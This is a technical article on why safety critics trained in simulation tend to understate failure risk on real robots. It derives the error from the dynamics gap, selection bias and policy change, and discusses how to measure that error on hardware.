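# Miscalibration of simulation-trained safety critics on real robots

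## How safety critics and recovery policies work, and how they reach a real robot

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely a robot's next action is to end in failure, such as a fall, a collision or a dropped object. The robot checks each action with the critic before carrying it out. If the estimate is too high, the robot does something else, and in many designs a second controller, the recovery policy, takes over until the danger has passed. Engineers often train critics in simulation, where falls cause no damage. But the estimates then reflect the simulator's physics rather than the real world's, so the real robot may fail in situations that the critic scored as safe.

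### The learning problem

Safety critics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. At each time step the robot is in some state (its joint angles and velocities, and perhaps a camera image) and takes an action (such as a set of joint targets or a small displacement of the gripper). A policy is the rule that picks an action given the state, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. The robot then enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. A Q-function estimates how much reward the robot will collect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

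A transition is the record of a single step. Many learning algorithms store old transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. These transitions can come from a policy other than the one being trained, or even from a different machine, so a critic can start training on data collected elsewhere.

A designer could handle safety through the reward, by subtracting a penalty for every fall. The reward then has to balance falls against speed, and Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* that the weights need tuning by hand and often fail to carry over to new tasks or environments. The alternative is a separate failure signal $c$, which is 1 if the current state is a violation (an event the robot must avoid) and 0 otherwise. The policy then has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the discounted chance of a violation under a fixed limit.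 This yes-or-no signal is crude but easy to provide. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to be Safe* that recognising a fall is easy, while specifying in advance all the conditions that lead to one is very hard. The critic has to learn those conditions from the data.

### The safety-critic equation

A safety critic is a Q-function for the violation signal in place of the reward. Its defining equation is recursive:

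$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action being considered, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. If $s$ is already a violation, $c$ is 1, the second term vanishes and the score is 1. The episode ends there, so nothing later can add to the score. Otherwise, the score comes entirely from the second term, where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible next states and the actions the policy might choose in them. The risk discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, a factor between 0 and 1, shrinks the score for each step between the robot and the failure.

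The critic outputs a risk score, which is the probability of failure only when the risk discount is exactly 1. Below 1, the score depends on both how likely a failure is and how soon it would happen. If the first failure is certain to happen in exactly $k$ steps, the score is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. With a discount of 0.55, certain failure scores 0.0503 if it is five steps away and 0.028 if it is six steps away. A 9% chance of failure at the next step also scores about 0.05. Comparing risk scores with what a robot later does is therefore meaningful only if the outcomes are discounted in the same way.

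In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted critics for simulated navigation tasks at several discount factors. A higher discount factor made the score rise more gradually near an obstacle, which gave earlier warning of a collision. When they set it too high, the predicted risk spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

Training works on sampled transitions. For each one, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. Since the right-hand side contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, knowledge of a failure spreads backwards from the violation, one step at a time. (In practice a slowly updated copy of the network supplies that estimate, which keeps the training stable.)

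The critic therefore needs examples of failure, which somebody or something has to produce. The physics enters the equation only through $s'$, so if the transitions come from a simulator, training can at best produce a correct score for the simulator. Any dynamics gap (a difference between how the simulator and the real robot move from one state to the next) carries over into the score.

The critic's estimate also depends on the policy, which chooses $a'$. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that if the training data include a reckless early policy, the critic rates even a careful action as dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore collect the critic's data with a policy that the critic already restrains. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise train on data from the task policy and recovery policy acting together. A risk score is the chance of failure *under a particular controller*,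 so it can become wrong when the controller changes, even if the physics stay the same.

### Two ways to use the score

Both designs compare the risk score with a threshold. They differ in what happens to an action that fails the test.

SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning, is the method that Srinivasan and colleagues introduced, and it rejects and resamples. One control step goes like this:

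1. The robot observes its state, and the policy draws a batch of candidate actions.
2. The critic scores every candidate, and the algorithm throws out those above the threshold.
3. The algorithm picks one of the survivors at random, favouring those the policy was more likely to choose anyway.
4. If there are no survivors, the robot takes the candidate with the lowest risk score.

In the simulated tests, the action chosen by the last rule typically steadied the robot but lost most of the reward for the rest of the episode. Nothing ensures that this action is safe, because it is only the least risky of the candidates, which came from a policy trained mostly on the task.

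SQRL has two phases, starting with pretraining, in which the policy and the critic learn together in a setting where failures are tolerable. In fine-tuning (further training of an already trained policy or critic on new data), the policy learns a harder task while the critic filters its actions. The published procedure for this phase includes no step that updates the critic. With the default threshold of 0.1 and risk discount of 0.7, the filter blocks an action that leads to certain failure only if the failure is at most six steps away. A lower threshold makes the agent more cautious. In a simulated navigation task with two lava pits, an agent with a threshold of 0.05 took the long way around, while one with a threshold of 0.2 went between the pits.

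Recovery RL, the algorithm of Thananjeyan and colleagues, instead switches between two policies. At each step, the task policy proposes a single action, and the robot executes it if the critic's risk score for it is at or below the threshold. If the score is higher, the robot executes an action from the recovery policy, which is trained only to lower the risk score. Control returns to the task policy as soon as one of its proposals passes the test.

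After each step, the algorithm stores the result in two buffers. The recovery buffer, which is used to train the critic and the recovery policy, gets the action the robot executed and the violation signal. The task buffer gets the action the task policy *proposed*, paired with what happened next, even if the recovery policy was in control. Without this relabelling, the task policy would never learn that its bad proposals trigger the recovery policy, and would keep making them. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling in a simulated block-extraction task, the robot rarely succeeded.

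The critic scores an action along with the state, so it can stop a bad action before the robot takes it. A critic that scored only states could intervene only after the robot had reached a dangerous state.

Unlike resampling, a separate recovery policy gives the robot options that the task policy would never have proposed. It also makes the design more dependent on the critic. The recovery policy is trained to minimise the same score that decides when it takes over, so if the critic underestimates the danger in some region, the recovery policy takes over late and may then steer into that region. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried a version that plans ahead with a learned model of the dynamics, and it did better than the simpler version on simulated manipulation. They guessed that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

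Srinivasan and colleagues prove that filtering keeps the discounted chance of failure below the threshold. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the critic is exactly right about every state and action the robot meets, that the pretraining data cover all of them, and that each safe state has at least one safe action. The correct score is defined by the dynamics of the pretraining environment, so the guarantee does not hold for a robot that moves differently from its simulator, however good the training was.

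### Three routes to hardware

A safety critic can reach a real robot in three ways, which differ in where its training data come from and whether it keeps learning once deployed.

The most direct way to get a safety critic for a real robot is to train it on data from that robot. Recovery RL also tests its method in six simulated domains, but its physical experiment trained the critic this way. The robot was the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms and rather imprecise control. It had to bring its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles, using only overhead camera images. Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrained the critic on 6,000 transitions from the real machine, 649 of which contained violations. They collected the violations by placing the instrument at random points in the workspace and driving it towards the nearest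 obstacle. The critic then kept learning during the task. Because none of the data came from a simulator, the experiment cannot show how well a critic trained in simulation works on a real robot. Training in simulation is meant to avoid this kind of data collection, which here involved several hundred deliberate collisions with an expensive instrument.

The second route is to train the critic in simulation and freeze it. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that ran at up to 3.1 m/s among obstacles. They trained a risk estimator on 200,000 simulated episodes of the fast running policy and put it on the robot without further training. The estimator's inputs are the body's velocities, the goal's position, and eleven distances to surrounding obstacles. When its score crosses a threshold, the system searches for a velocity command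 that the estimator rates as safe, and a recovery policy carries it out. Unlike the score in the equation above, this one is a reach-avoid value, roughly between −1 and 1. Its sign indicates whether the running policy will reach its goal without a collision, so the value can't be read as a failure probability.

On the real robot, the full system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three test sites. This is good evidence that a frozen estimator can be useful on hardware, but weak evidence about how accurate its scores are. The success rate depends on the whole system, including the running policy, and ten runs is a small sample. Even ten runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

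Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL only in simulation, in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and left real robots to future work. SQRL still seems to belong on this route, because they list simulation among the places where a robot might learn about safety, along with slow movement, human supervision and existing records of accidents. The closest they came to a change of physics was a simulated quadruped whose foot friction rose by 25% between the two phases, and a variant with randomised friction and masses. More recent research also uses simulated shifts in place of real robots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic for a simulated Unitree Go2 and tests it under controlled shifts from one simulated setting to another, with uneven ground, sensor noise and pushes.

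On the third route, the critic starts in simulation and keeps learning on the robot. This lets it learn from simulated failures and then from the robot's real physics, but it has to protect the robot while its scores are least reliable. Fine-tuning simulation-trained *controllers* on real robots was already common when *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) observed that existing methods did not account for the robot's safety during the real-world phase.

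Several systems fall between the routes. Hsu and colleagues pretrain a safety critic and a backup policy in varied simulations, then fine-tune them in a "Lab" stage with more specific and realistic settings, such as realistic room layouts, before a quadruped runs the result in real rooms. *SafeLoop* (2026) is a system for robot arms that backs up to an earlier safe position when risk builds. Its risk predictor is fine-tuned on labelled real images, while the module that decides when to back up is transferred from simulation unchanged. Across three physical tasks, with 25 runs each, hazards fell by about 78% on average. Because the risk predictor was fine-tuned on real images, that reduction cannot be credited to simulation training alone.

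### When the score is wrong

A critic is miscalibrated when its risk scores differ systematically from the failures that follow. One fall after a score of 0.02 is little evidence of miscalibration, because low-risk actions sometimes fail. A critic can rank actions perfectly and still be miscalibrated. If all its scores are half what they should be, dangerous actions can fall below the fixed threshold and be allowed. The level of risk in simulation may be especially unreliable. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, compared policies in matched simulated and physical scenes. Task success agreed closely between the two (a correlation of 0.91), but violation rates showed no association (0.09), though these are rates for whole policies rather than a critic's scores.

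Miscalibration produces two kinds of mistake at the threshold. In a missed warning, the risk score stays below the threshold before a violation. In the da Vinci experiment, for instance, the recovery policy was inactive when the violations occurred. A false alarm blocks an action that would have been safe. False alarms are harder to find because the robot never executes the blocked action, so nobody sees the outcome.

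Scores that are too low can also delay a warning without suppressing it. The da Vinci experiment used a risk discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. With those settings, if the robot will certainly collide unless the recovery policy intervenes, an accurate critic's scores cross the threshold five steps before the collision. Scores at half the correct value cross it three steps before. Whether the recovery policy can still prevent the crash in three steps depends on how fast the robot can stop.

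The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. After a missed warning, the robot may damage itself or something around it, and somebody has to clean up and reset the scene before work can continue. A false alarm usually causes a delay. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which studies monitors that predict whether a humanoid can still come to a safe stop, gives this imbalance as a reason to prefer cautious predictions on hardware, but acknowledges that they lead to frequent interventions.

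Safeguards can prevent collisions but make a robot run out of time much more often. In simulation, the safeguards of He and colleagues cut the collision rate from 21.7% to 5.7%, but raised the share of runs in which the robot neither collided nor reached its goal in time from 1.0% to 15.2%. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a robot dog in a corridor. It is less clearly worthwhile for a humanoid, because the intervention can itself be dangerous if a false alarm makes the robot halt mid-stride and it falls over.

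## Why a critic learned in simulation understates risk on the robot

Even if a critic's risk scores are exactly right for the simulated robot, they can be wrong for the real one. The size of the error follows algebraically from the safety-critic equation. In practice, no critic is exact even for its own simulator, and several common training errors lower its scores further.

### The error that the dynamics gap causes

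Take one fixed policy. Write $Q_{\text{sim}}$ for the critic's scores, which are correct in the simulator, and $Q_{\text{real}}$ for the scores that would be correct on the robot. Both satisfy the safety-critic equation with the same policy, violation signal and risk discount, here written $\gamma$ for short. They differ only in how the next state $s'$ comes about. Let $V_{\text{sim}}(s')$ be the critic's score for state $s'$, averaged over the actions the policy might take there, and define $V_{\text{real}}(s')$ in the same way. If the current state is not a violation, subtracting one equation from the other gives

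$$Q_{\text{real}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{sim}}(s,a) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{real}}(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')]\right)$$

Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')]$ inside the bracket splits the difference into two parts. One part compares the same critic's scores at the states the robot really reaches and at the states the simulator would have produced:

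$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[V_{\text{sim}}(s')]$$

The other part is $V_{\text{real}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s')$, which is the original difference again, one step later. The same split applies to it, and then to the step after that. Repeating it until the first violation, at step $T$, gives

$$Q_{\text{real}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{sim}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,\delta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

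So the real risk minus the simulated risk is a discounted sum of one-step differences $\delta$, collected along the path of the real robot.

For example, a quadruped might step onto a polished floor. In the simulator its foot grips, and the next state scores 0.05. On the real floor the foot slides half the time, which leaves the body tilted in a state that scores 0.25. The average score of the real next state is 0.15, so $\delta$ is 0.10 at this step.

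A mismatch matters only if it changes the score. If the real robot drifts a centimetre further left than the simulated one, $\delta$ is close to zero in the middle of an empty room but could be large at the top of a staircase. A simulator can therefore reproduce a robot's motion well on average and still produce a bad safety critic if its errors fall in the few places where risk changes quickly.

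*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) lists many sources of mismatch between simulation and the real robot. For legged robots, these include actuation, timing, balance, contact, terrain and whole-body dynamics. For arms, it adds material properties and the physics of soft objects. According to the survey, the same overall performance figure can also hide quite different simulator errors, which is a reason not to judge a critic by the task success rate.

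### Which way the error goes

If $\delta$ is mostly positive along the robot's path, the critic understates the risk, and its warnings come late or not at all. If $\delta$ is mostly negative, the critic overstates the risk and gives false alarms. The algebra gives no reason to expect one sign over the other. A simulator with too much friction could prevent slips that would happen on the real robot, while one with too little could add many falls to the critic's training data that the real robot would never have.

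A recovery policy learns in the simulator to reach states with low risk scores. Its actions suit the simulated friction, masses and motor delays, so the simulated next state is already close to the safest one it can reach. Most deviations from that state lead to riskier ones, which gives a reason to expect the robot's next state to score higher than the simulated one. This argument is weaker for a task policy that ignores risk, because such a policy has no special reason to reach low-scoring states.

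Engineers probably add to the tendency. They repair the simulator when its gripper keeps dropping things, because that gets in the way of training, but they have no reason to look into a simulated gripper that holds on too well until the real one drops something.

Simulated failure rates have been both too high and too low compared with those on real robots, though these cases don't come from safety critics. *Why did I fail?* (2022) learned a model of success probability from simulated cube stacking and tested it on two real robots without retraining. The real success rate fell at smaller placement offsets than the model predicted, around 2 or 3.5 cm, so the model understated the chance of failure in that range. The model still matched the real results well enough overall for the paper's purpose of explaining failures after they happened, but a safety critic also has to be accurate where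 success starts to drop.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) found the opposite error. The simulated robot failed to grip its object 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the physical robot. A critic trained in that simulator would have given many false alarms. The researchers then replaced placeholder values for inertia, materials and joint limits with realistic estimates. The simulated failure rate fell to 1.6%, while the rate on the real system was 2.0%. The 2.0% figure comes from two failures in 100 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

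The matched robot-arm tests in *MANIGUARD* suggest that a simulator can reproduce how a policy fails but misestimate how often. One policy knocked over the object in front of a drawer before opening it, both in simulation and on the physical arm. But of the six cases where one policy had a strictly higher violation rate than another in simulation, the ranking held in only two on the physical arm. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since each rate came from 30 runs and can easily be off by nine percentage points.

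### A worked example with a constant chance of failure

Suppose the robot has the same chance $p$ of failing at every step, whatever it does. If it fails at the next step, the discounted score is $\gamma$. If it survives, it is back where it started, with the same score as before. The score $x$ therefore satisfies $x = \gamma\,(p + (1-p)\,x)$, which gives

$$x = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Let the risk discount be 0.8 and the threshold 0.3. The simulated robot has a 5% chance of falling per step, and the real one has a 15% chance.

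| Chance of failure per step | Correct risk score | Chance of failing within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (simulator) | 0.167 | 40% |
| 10.7% (score equals the threshold) | 0.300 | 68% |
| 15% (real robot) | 0.375 | 80% |

The correct score on the robot is above the threshold, so the recovery policy should take over at once. But the critic outputs 0.167, so the recovery policy does not take over. The critic will keep outputting 0.167 at every step until the robot falls, because the robot's state contains no information showing that the floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

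The formula for the error gives the same answer. A failure scores 1, a surviving state scores 0.167, and failure at each step is 10 percentage points more likely on the real robot than in simulation. So $\delta$ is $0.10 \times 0.833$, or 0.083 per step. Summing $\delta$ over future steps, weighted by the discount and the robot's 85% chance of surviving each step, gives 0.208, the gap between 0.375 and 0.167.

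Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.125 would fix the problem if an engineer knew that the real odds of failure were always three times the simulated odds. But that ratio can change from one floor to the next, so a threshold low enough for the polished floor may stop the robot constantly on carpet.

### Why the general bound helps so little

In most cases nobody knows $\delta$, but it may be possible to say how different the two next-state distributions can be. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If this distance is at most $d$ for every state and action, then $\delta$ can't be larger than $d$ in either direction, because risk scores lie between 0 and 1. Adding up the discounted steps gives

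$$\left|Q_{\text{real}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{sim}}(s,a)\right| \le \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = \frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}$$

In the worked example, $d$ is 0.1 because the robot and the simulator differ by 10 percentage points of probability. The bound is then 0.4, about twice the true error of 0.208. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful here, since a score of 0.167 could mean a real risk anywhere from 0 to 0.567. With a threshold of 0.3, even a score of zero would not prove an action safe.

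Lower risk discounts shrink the bound, but the designs that use them also tend to have lower thresholds. With the SQRL defaults, a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, a score of zero proves safety only if $d$ is below 0.043. With the da Vinci settings of 0.55 and 0.05, $d$ must be below 0.041. In both cases, the simulator may misplace only about 4% of the probability at any step, in any state the robot could reach.

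Total variation is also a harsh way to compare physics, because it measures how much two distributions overlap, not how far apart they are. If the simulator and the robot were both deterministic and their next states differed by a millimetre, the total variation distance would be 1, the largest possible value. Random noise reduces the distance. For two normal distributions with the same spread, shifting one mean by a quarter of a standard deviation gives a distance of about 0.1.

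Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, prove an undiscounted version of such a bound by using more of the machine's structure. They train a policy on a simplified model and deploy it on a fuller one, with a quadrotor as the example. In the simplified model, the policy sets the quadrotor's tilt directly. In the fuller model, a low-level controller has to bring the quadrotor to that tilt, and it lags behind. If the policy stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta_0$ in the simplified model, then in the fuller one it stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

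$$1-\delta_0-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\left(e_0+\beta D\right)$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tracking error and $D$ is an upper bound on how much the commanded tilt changes over the run. The constant $\alpha$ describes how slowly tracking errors die out, $\beta$ how strongly a changing command creates new ones, and $L$ how strongly a tilt error affects the quadrotor's next position and velocity.

This is more useful than $d$ alone, because engineers can measure tracking error and improve the controller. But the sum of all the one-step mismatches is subtracted from the guarantee, so it works best when tracking errors shrink over time. A steady mismatch of 0.01 per step would reduce the guarantee to zero in 100 steps. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree exactly once the tilt is right. It has no term for effects that neither model includes, such as a gust of wind or a worn propeller.

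### Errors that exist before transfer

Everything so far assumed that the critic is exact in its simulator. If it isn't, each step also adds to the sum the amount by which the critic fails to satisfy its own equation under the simulated dynamics. The two kinds of error can cancel, but there is no reason to rely on that.

A critic can underestimate risk when it sees too few failures in simulation. Suppose many similar situations each have a true 5% chance of failure, and the simulated robot meets each one ten times. About 60% of these situations will produce no failures and look perfectly safe. The other 40% will have an observed failure rate of at least 10%, which is at least twice the true rate. The average is correct, but the typical situation looks too safe. A neural network can reduce this error by pooling similar situations, if they really are similar.

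A critic whose scores start near zero also understates risk until failure examples raise them to the correct value. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the arithmetic for a lookup table, where each update removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and perfectly correct targets, 35% of the initial error remains after ten updates. Dangerous states start with the largest errors, and they get the fewest updates because a careful policy visits them least.

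Some designs deliberately lower the critic's risk estimates. *Safety Modulation* (2025) trains its safety critic with an added penalty on the size of the cost function to prevent overestimation of future risk. This may be sensible if false alarms are ruining the task in simulation, but it removes a margin that might have been useful on a robot whose dynamics differ from the simulator's by an unknown amount.

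**States missing from the data.** A neural network gives a score for any input, including states that never occurred in training. Training doesn't directly constrain the scores for those states, so they could be too high or too low, depending on how the network extrapolates. The dynamics gap makes this worse, because different physics can carry the real robot into states that the simulated robot never visited. For example, if simulated feet never slid, the data may not include a body tilted sideways with one leg stretched out, and the critic would have to extrapolate to score that posture.

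States missing from the training data are a separate problem from inaccurate physics, which a better simulator would fix. A wider range of starting positions could fill in those states without changing the dynamics. Some methods instead raise the critic's risk estimates where data are scarce. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) does this for unsafe and unfamiliar actions, and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of several critics' estimates.

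**Selection.** The most systematic error appears when a policy uses the critic to choose its actions. Suppose the critic's scores are right on average but noisy, so that each estimate is the true risk $Q$ plus an error $\epsilon$ with mean zero. A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate tends to pick one whose error is negative. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\min_a\left(Q(s,a)+\epsilon_a\right)\right] \le \min_a Q(s,a)$$

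If ten actions all have a true risk of 0.30, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.22 on average. A robot that chooses the action with the lowest estimate will therefore understate its risk by about a quarter on average, even though the critic has no overall bias.

Filtering has a similar effect. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and ten candidate actions each have a true risk of 0.35, so all ten should be rejected. With the same errors, each has a 16% chance of scoring below the threshold, and at least one of the ten passes 82% of the time. Real critics make similar errors on similar actions, so the 82% figure is too high for a batch of nearly identical candidates.

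Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this bias in algorithms that learn a task under a limit on total cost, where cost counts safety violations. These algorithms give cost an adjustable penalty weight, and whenever the weight is above zero, the policy learns to reduce the critic's estimate of the cost. Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, a standard algorithm of this type that learns from a replay buffer. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. They report "severe underestimation" on both example tasks and frequent breaches of the cost limit.

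Gao and colleagues ran a more precise version of the check, with 1,000 episodes per comparison, on two other algorithms, constrained policy optimization and PID Lagrangian. Both consistently underestimated cost across the simulated environments. These algorithms learn from data gathered by the current policy, so old data in a replay buffer cannot fully explain the bias, though they probably make it worse. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same bias for policies trained entirely on a fixed dataset.

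Wu and colleagues also showed that the bias affects safety. Their method trains several cost critics and adds a margin to the cost estimate where the critics disagree. When they set the margin to zero, violations rose markedly, and in two of the simulated navigation tasks the policy never learned to respect the cost limit. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that noisy estimates allowed the unsafe behaviour.

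The size of the bias for a robot's safety critic is much less clear. Both papers show it only as curves, not percentages, and the curves would not translate directly into risk scores because the costs in their tasks can add up to well over 1. The discount matters even more. An estimate that is too low becomes part of the training target for earlier states, so the error builds up. If each target is too low by a further 0.01, the total error settles at $0.01\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. That is 0.99 at the discount of 0.99 used in both papers, but only 0.012 to 0.023 at the discounts of 0.55 to 0.7 used in Recovery RL and SQRL. A lower discount therefore prevents much of this build-up, but it also gives less advance warning.

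All of these measurements compare a critic with the simulator that trained it. On a real robot, the selection error adds to the error from the dynamics gap, and it may also be harder to remove. During ordinary training, a policy that drifts towards an action whose risk the critic underestimates soon produces failures, and the critic learns from them. A frozen critic can't learn from failures, so a policy that keeps learning on the robot can settle on the actions whose risk the critic underestimates. In SQRL's fine-tuning phase, the critic stays fixed while the policy's objective favours actions with low risk scores.

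### The controller behind the score

The derivation above kept the policy fixed. If the robot follows a new policy $\pi'$ instead of the policy $\pi$ from the simulator, the one-step difference becomes

$$\delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real},\,\pi'}\left[Q_{\text{sim}}(s',a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim},\,\pi}\left[Q_{\text{sim}}(s',a')\right]$$

and the rest of the derivation goes through unchanged. Even with a perfect simulator, $\delta$ is positive when the new policy chooses actions that the critic rates as riskier. Gao and colleagues prove a related bound for two policies under the same physics, and it grows with the total variation distance between them.

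The recovery policy is more worrying than the task policy. In Recovery RL, an action can get a low risk score because the recovery policy usually rescues the robot afterwards. Suppose the recovery policy succeeds 95% of the time in simulation but only 70% on hardware, where the motors respond a little later. The chance of failure after a handover to the recovery policy then rises from 5% to 30%. Every risk score that depends on the simulated rescue rate is now too low, including scores for states well before the handover, where the robot moves just as it did in simulation.

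Lower speed limits, or an operator with a stop button, can make the real controller safer than the simulated one, so the critic's scores overstate the risk. SQRL has an error of this kind built in. Its critic is supposed to describe the filtered policy, but Srinivasan and colleagues draw the next action in each training target from the *unfiltered* policy. They do this because the critic rated most actions as dangerous early in training, and filtering the targets as well made it reject nearly everything useful. The scores should therefore be somewhat too high for a robot that has the filter switched on. This gives SQRL a small accidental safety margin, though nobody has shown it is large enough to cover a dynamics gap.

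### Where SQRL's safety theorem breaks

A proof by contradiction shows that SQRL's filter keeps the discounted chance of failure below the threshold. A policy that exceeded the threshold would at some point have to take an action with a high chance of leading to failure. An exact critic would have scored that action above the threshold, so the filter would have removed it. The proof relies on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues say they make for the analysis and not in their experiments.

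The conclusion assumes a critic that is exact in the pretraining environment, so it can be false on the real robot even when that assumption holds. Suppose an action never leads to a fall in simulation, so an exact critic scores it 0, but leads to a fall 30% of the time on the real floor. With the default risk discount of 0.7, the correct score is at least 0.21, more than twice the default threshold. Because the critic still scores the action 0, the filter allows it every time.

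The theorem also requires the pretraining data to cover every state and action that occurs during fine-tuning. During pretraining, SQRL favors actions that score just below the threshold, so the critic sees many examples near the simulator's border between safe and unsafe. But if the real robot starts to slip at a lower speed, its border lies among states that were well within the safe region in simulation, which this sampling does not target.

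The proof also assumes, less obviously, that any transition into a violation has a probability of either zero or more than the threshold. This excludes small, steady risks, and the proof has to exclude them. In the constant-failure example with the SQRL defaults, a 4.7% chance of failure at every step gives a score of 0.099. Even an exact critic would allow that risk, though the robot would have a 99% chance of failing within 100 steps. Real robots have many small risks like this, such as a foot that occasionally lands on a loose cable. A simulator may have none of them, so the assumption can hold in simulation and fail on the robot.

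The remaining assumption, that every safe state has a safe action, is very weak as written. It requires only some chance of reaching another safe state, which would be true on almost any robot. But the filter can keep the risk below the threshold only if some action's real risk is below it, and a robot with weaker motors than in simulation may sometimes have no such action.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem, but they are limited. In simulation, the quadruped fell in around 5% of attempts while learning to run faster, about a third as often as without the critic. The test with changed physics used higher foot friction. Extra grip probably prevents more falls than it causes in a walking robot, so a critic trained at the lower friction would tend to overestimate risk. Lowering the friction would have tested the case where the critic underestimates risk.

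## How to measure a safety critic's error on hardware

The one-step differences that make a simulation-trained critic wrong are usually unknown, but an engineer can measure their combined effect. The robot logs the critic's risk score for each action, and the engineer later compares the scores with the failures that followed. Choosing the right outcome to compare with the scores is hard, and so is collecting enough outcomes while trying to keep the robot from failing.

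### The label for a risk score

The outcome needs the same discount as the score. Counting from the state in which the critic scored the action, the label is

$$y = \begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k} & \text{if the first violation comes } k \text{ steps later}\\ 0 & \text{if no violation follows}\end{cases}$$

The average of $y$ over many repetitions of the same action in the same state equals the score that the safety-critic equation defines. With a discount of 0.55, a collision three steps ahead has a label of 0.166. An engineer who labelled it 1 would conclude that an accurate critic had understated the danger by a factor of six.

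Some labels are uncertain because a violation could have occurred after the recording ended. If a recording stops $m$ steps after the scored action without a violation, a later violation could have added at most $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{m+1}$ to the label. With a discount of 0.55 and ten more steps, that is 0.0014, which is negligible. With a discount of 0.99, it is still 0.36 after 100 steps, so the last few hundred steps of each recording are of little use for scoring.

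The label also depends on the length of a time step. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to fit a wrench over a nut, and a network to forecast failed attempts. The real arm's controller ran at a different frequency, so the same motion took about half as many steps as in simulation. Suppose a failure that was six steps away in simulation is three steps away on the robot. A critic with a discount of 0.55 gives a score of 0.028, while the label computed from the robot's steps is 0.166, even though the physics hasn't changed. Counting $k$ in units of the simulator's time step avoids this mismatch.

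Some critics need a different label. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains its critic on whether a simulated quadruped gets through a fixed number of steps without failing, so the matching label is yes or no. The training loss also rewards smoothness and consistency over time, which can move the score away from the true probability. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) train a critic in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot's workspace, to estimate the smallest safety margin along the rest of the path. As with the reach-avoid value on the Go1, only the sign of this estimate has a direct meaning, so an engineer can count missed warnings and false alarms but has no probability to check. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that, in general, value functions and barrier scores do not inherently correspond to a probability of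 staying safe.

### How early a correct critic can warn

Even a perfect critic can see only so far ahead. The recovery policy takes over only if the score for a certain failure in $k$ steps, $\gamma^k$ (again writing $\gamma$ for the risk discount), is above the threshold $\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms of $\gamma^k > \varepsilon$ and dividing by $\ln\gamma$, which is negative, gives

$$k < \frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln\gamma}$$

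With the da Vinci settings of 0.55 and 0.05, the right-hand side is 5.01, so the critic barely gives five steps of warning. If its scores were 1% too low, it would give four. The settings Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for their simulated tasks give warning distances ranging from two steps, for a maze, to eight steps, for extracting a block beside a moving arm.

These are upper limits because they assume that failure is certain. If failure has probability $p$, the threshold in the formula becomes $\varepsilon/p$, and with the da Vinci settings a collision with probability 0.5 triggers a warning only three steps ahead. Scores that are too low by a constant factor shorten the distance in the same way. Halving every score shortens it by about 1.2 steps at a discount of 0.55 and by 69 steps at 0.99.

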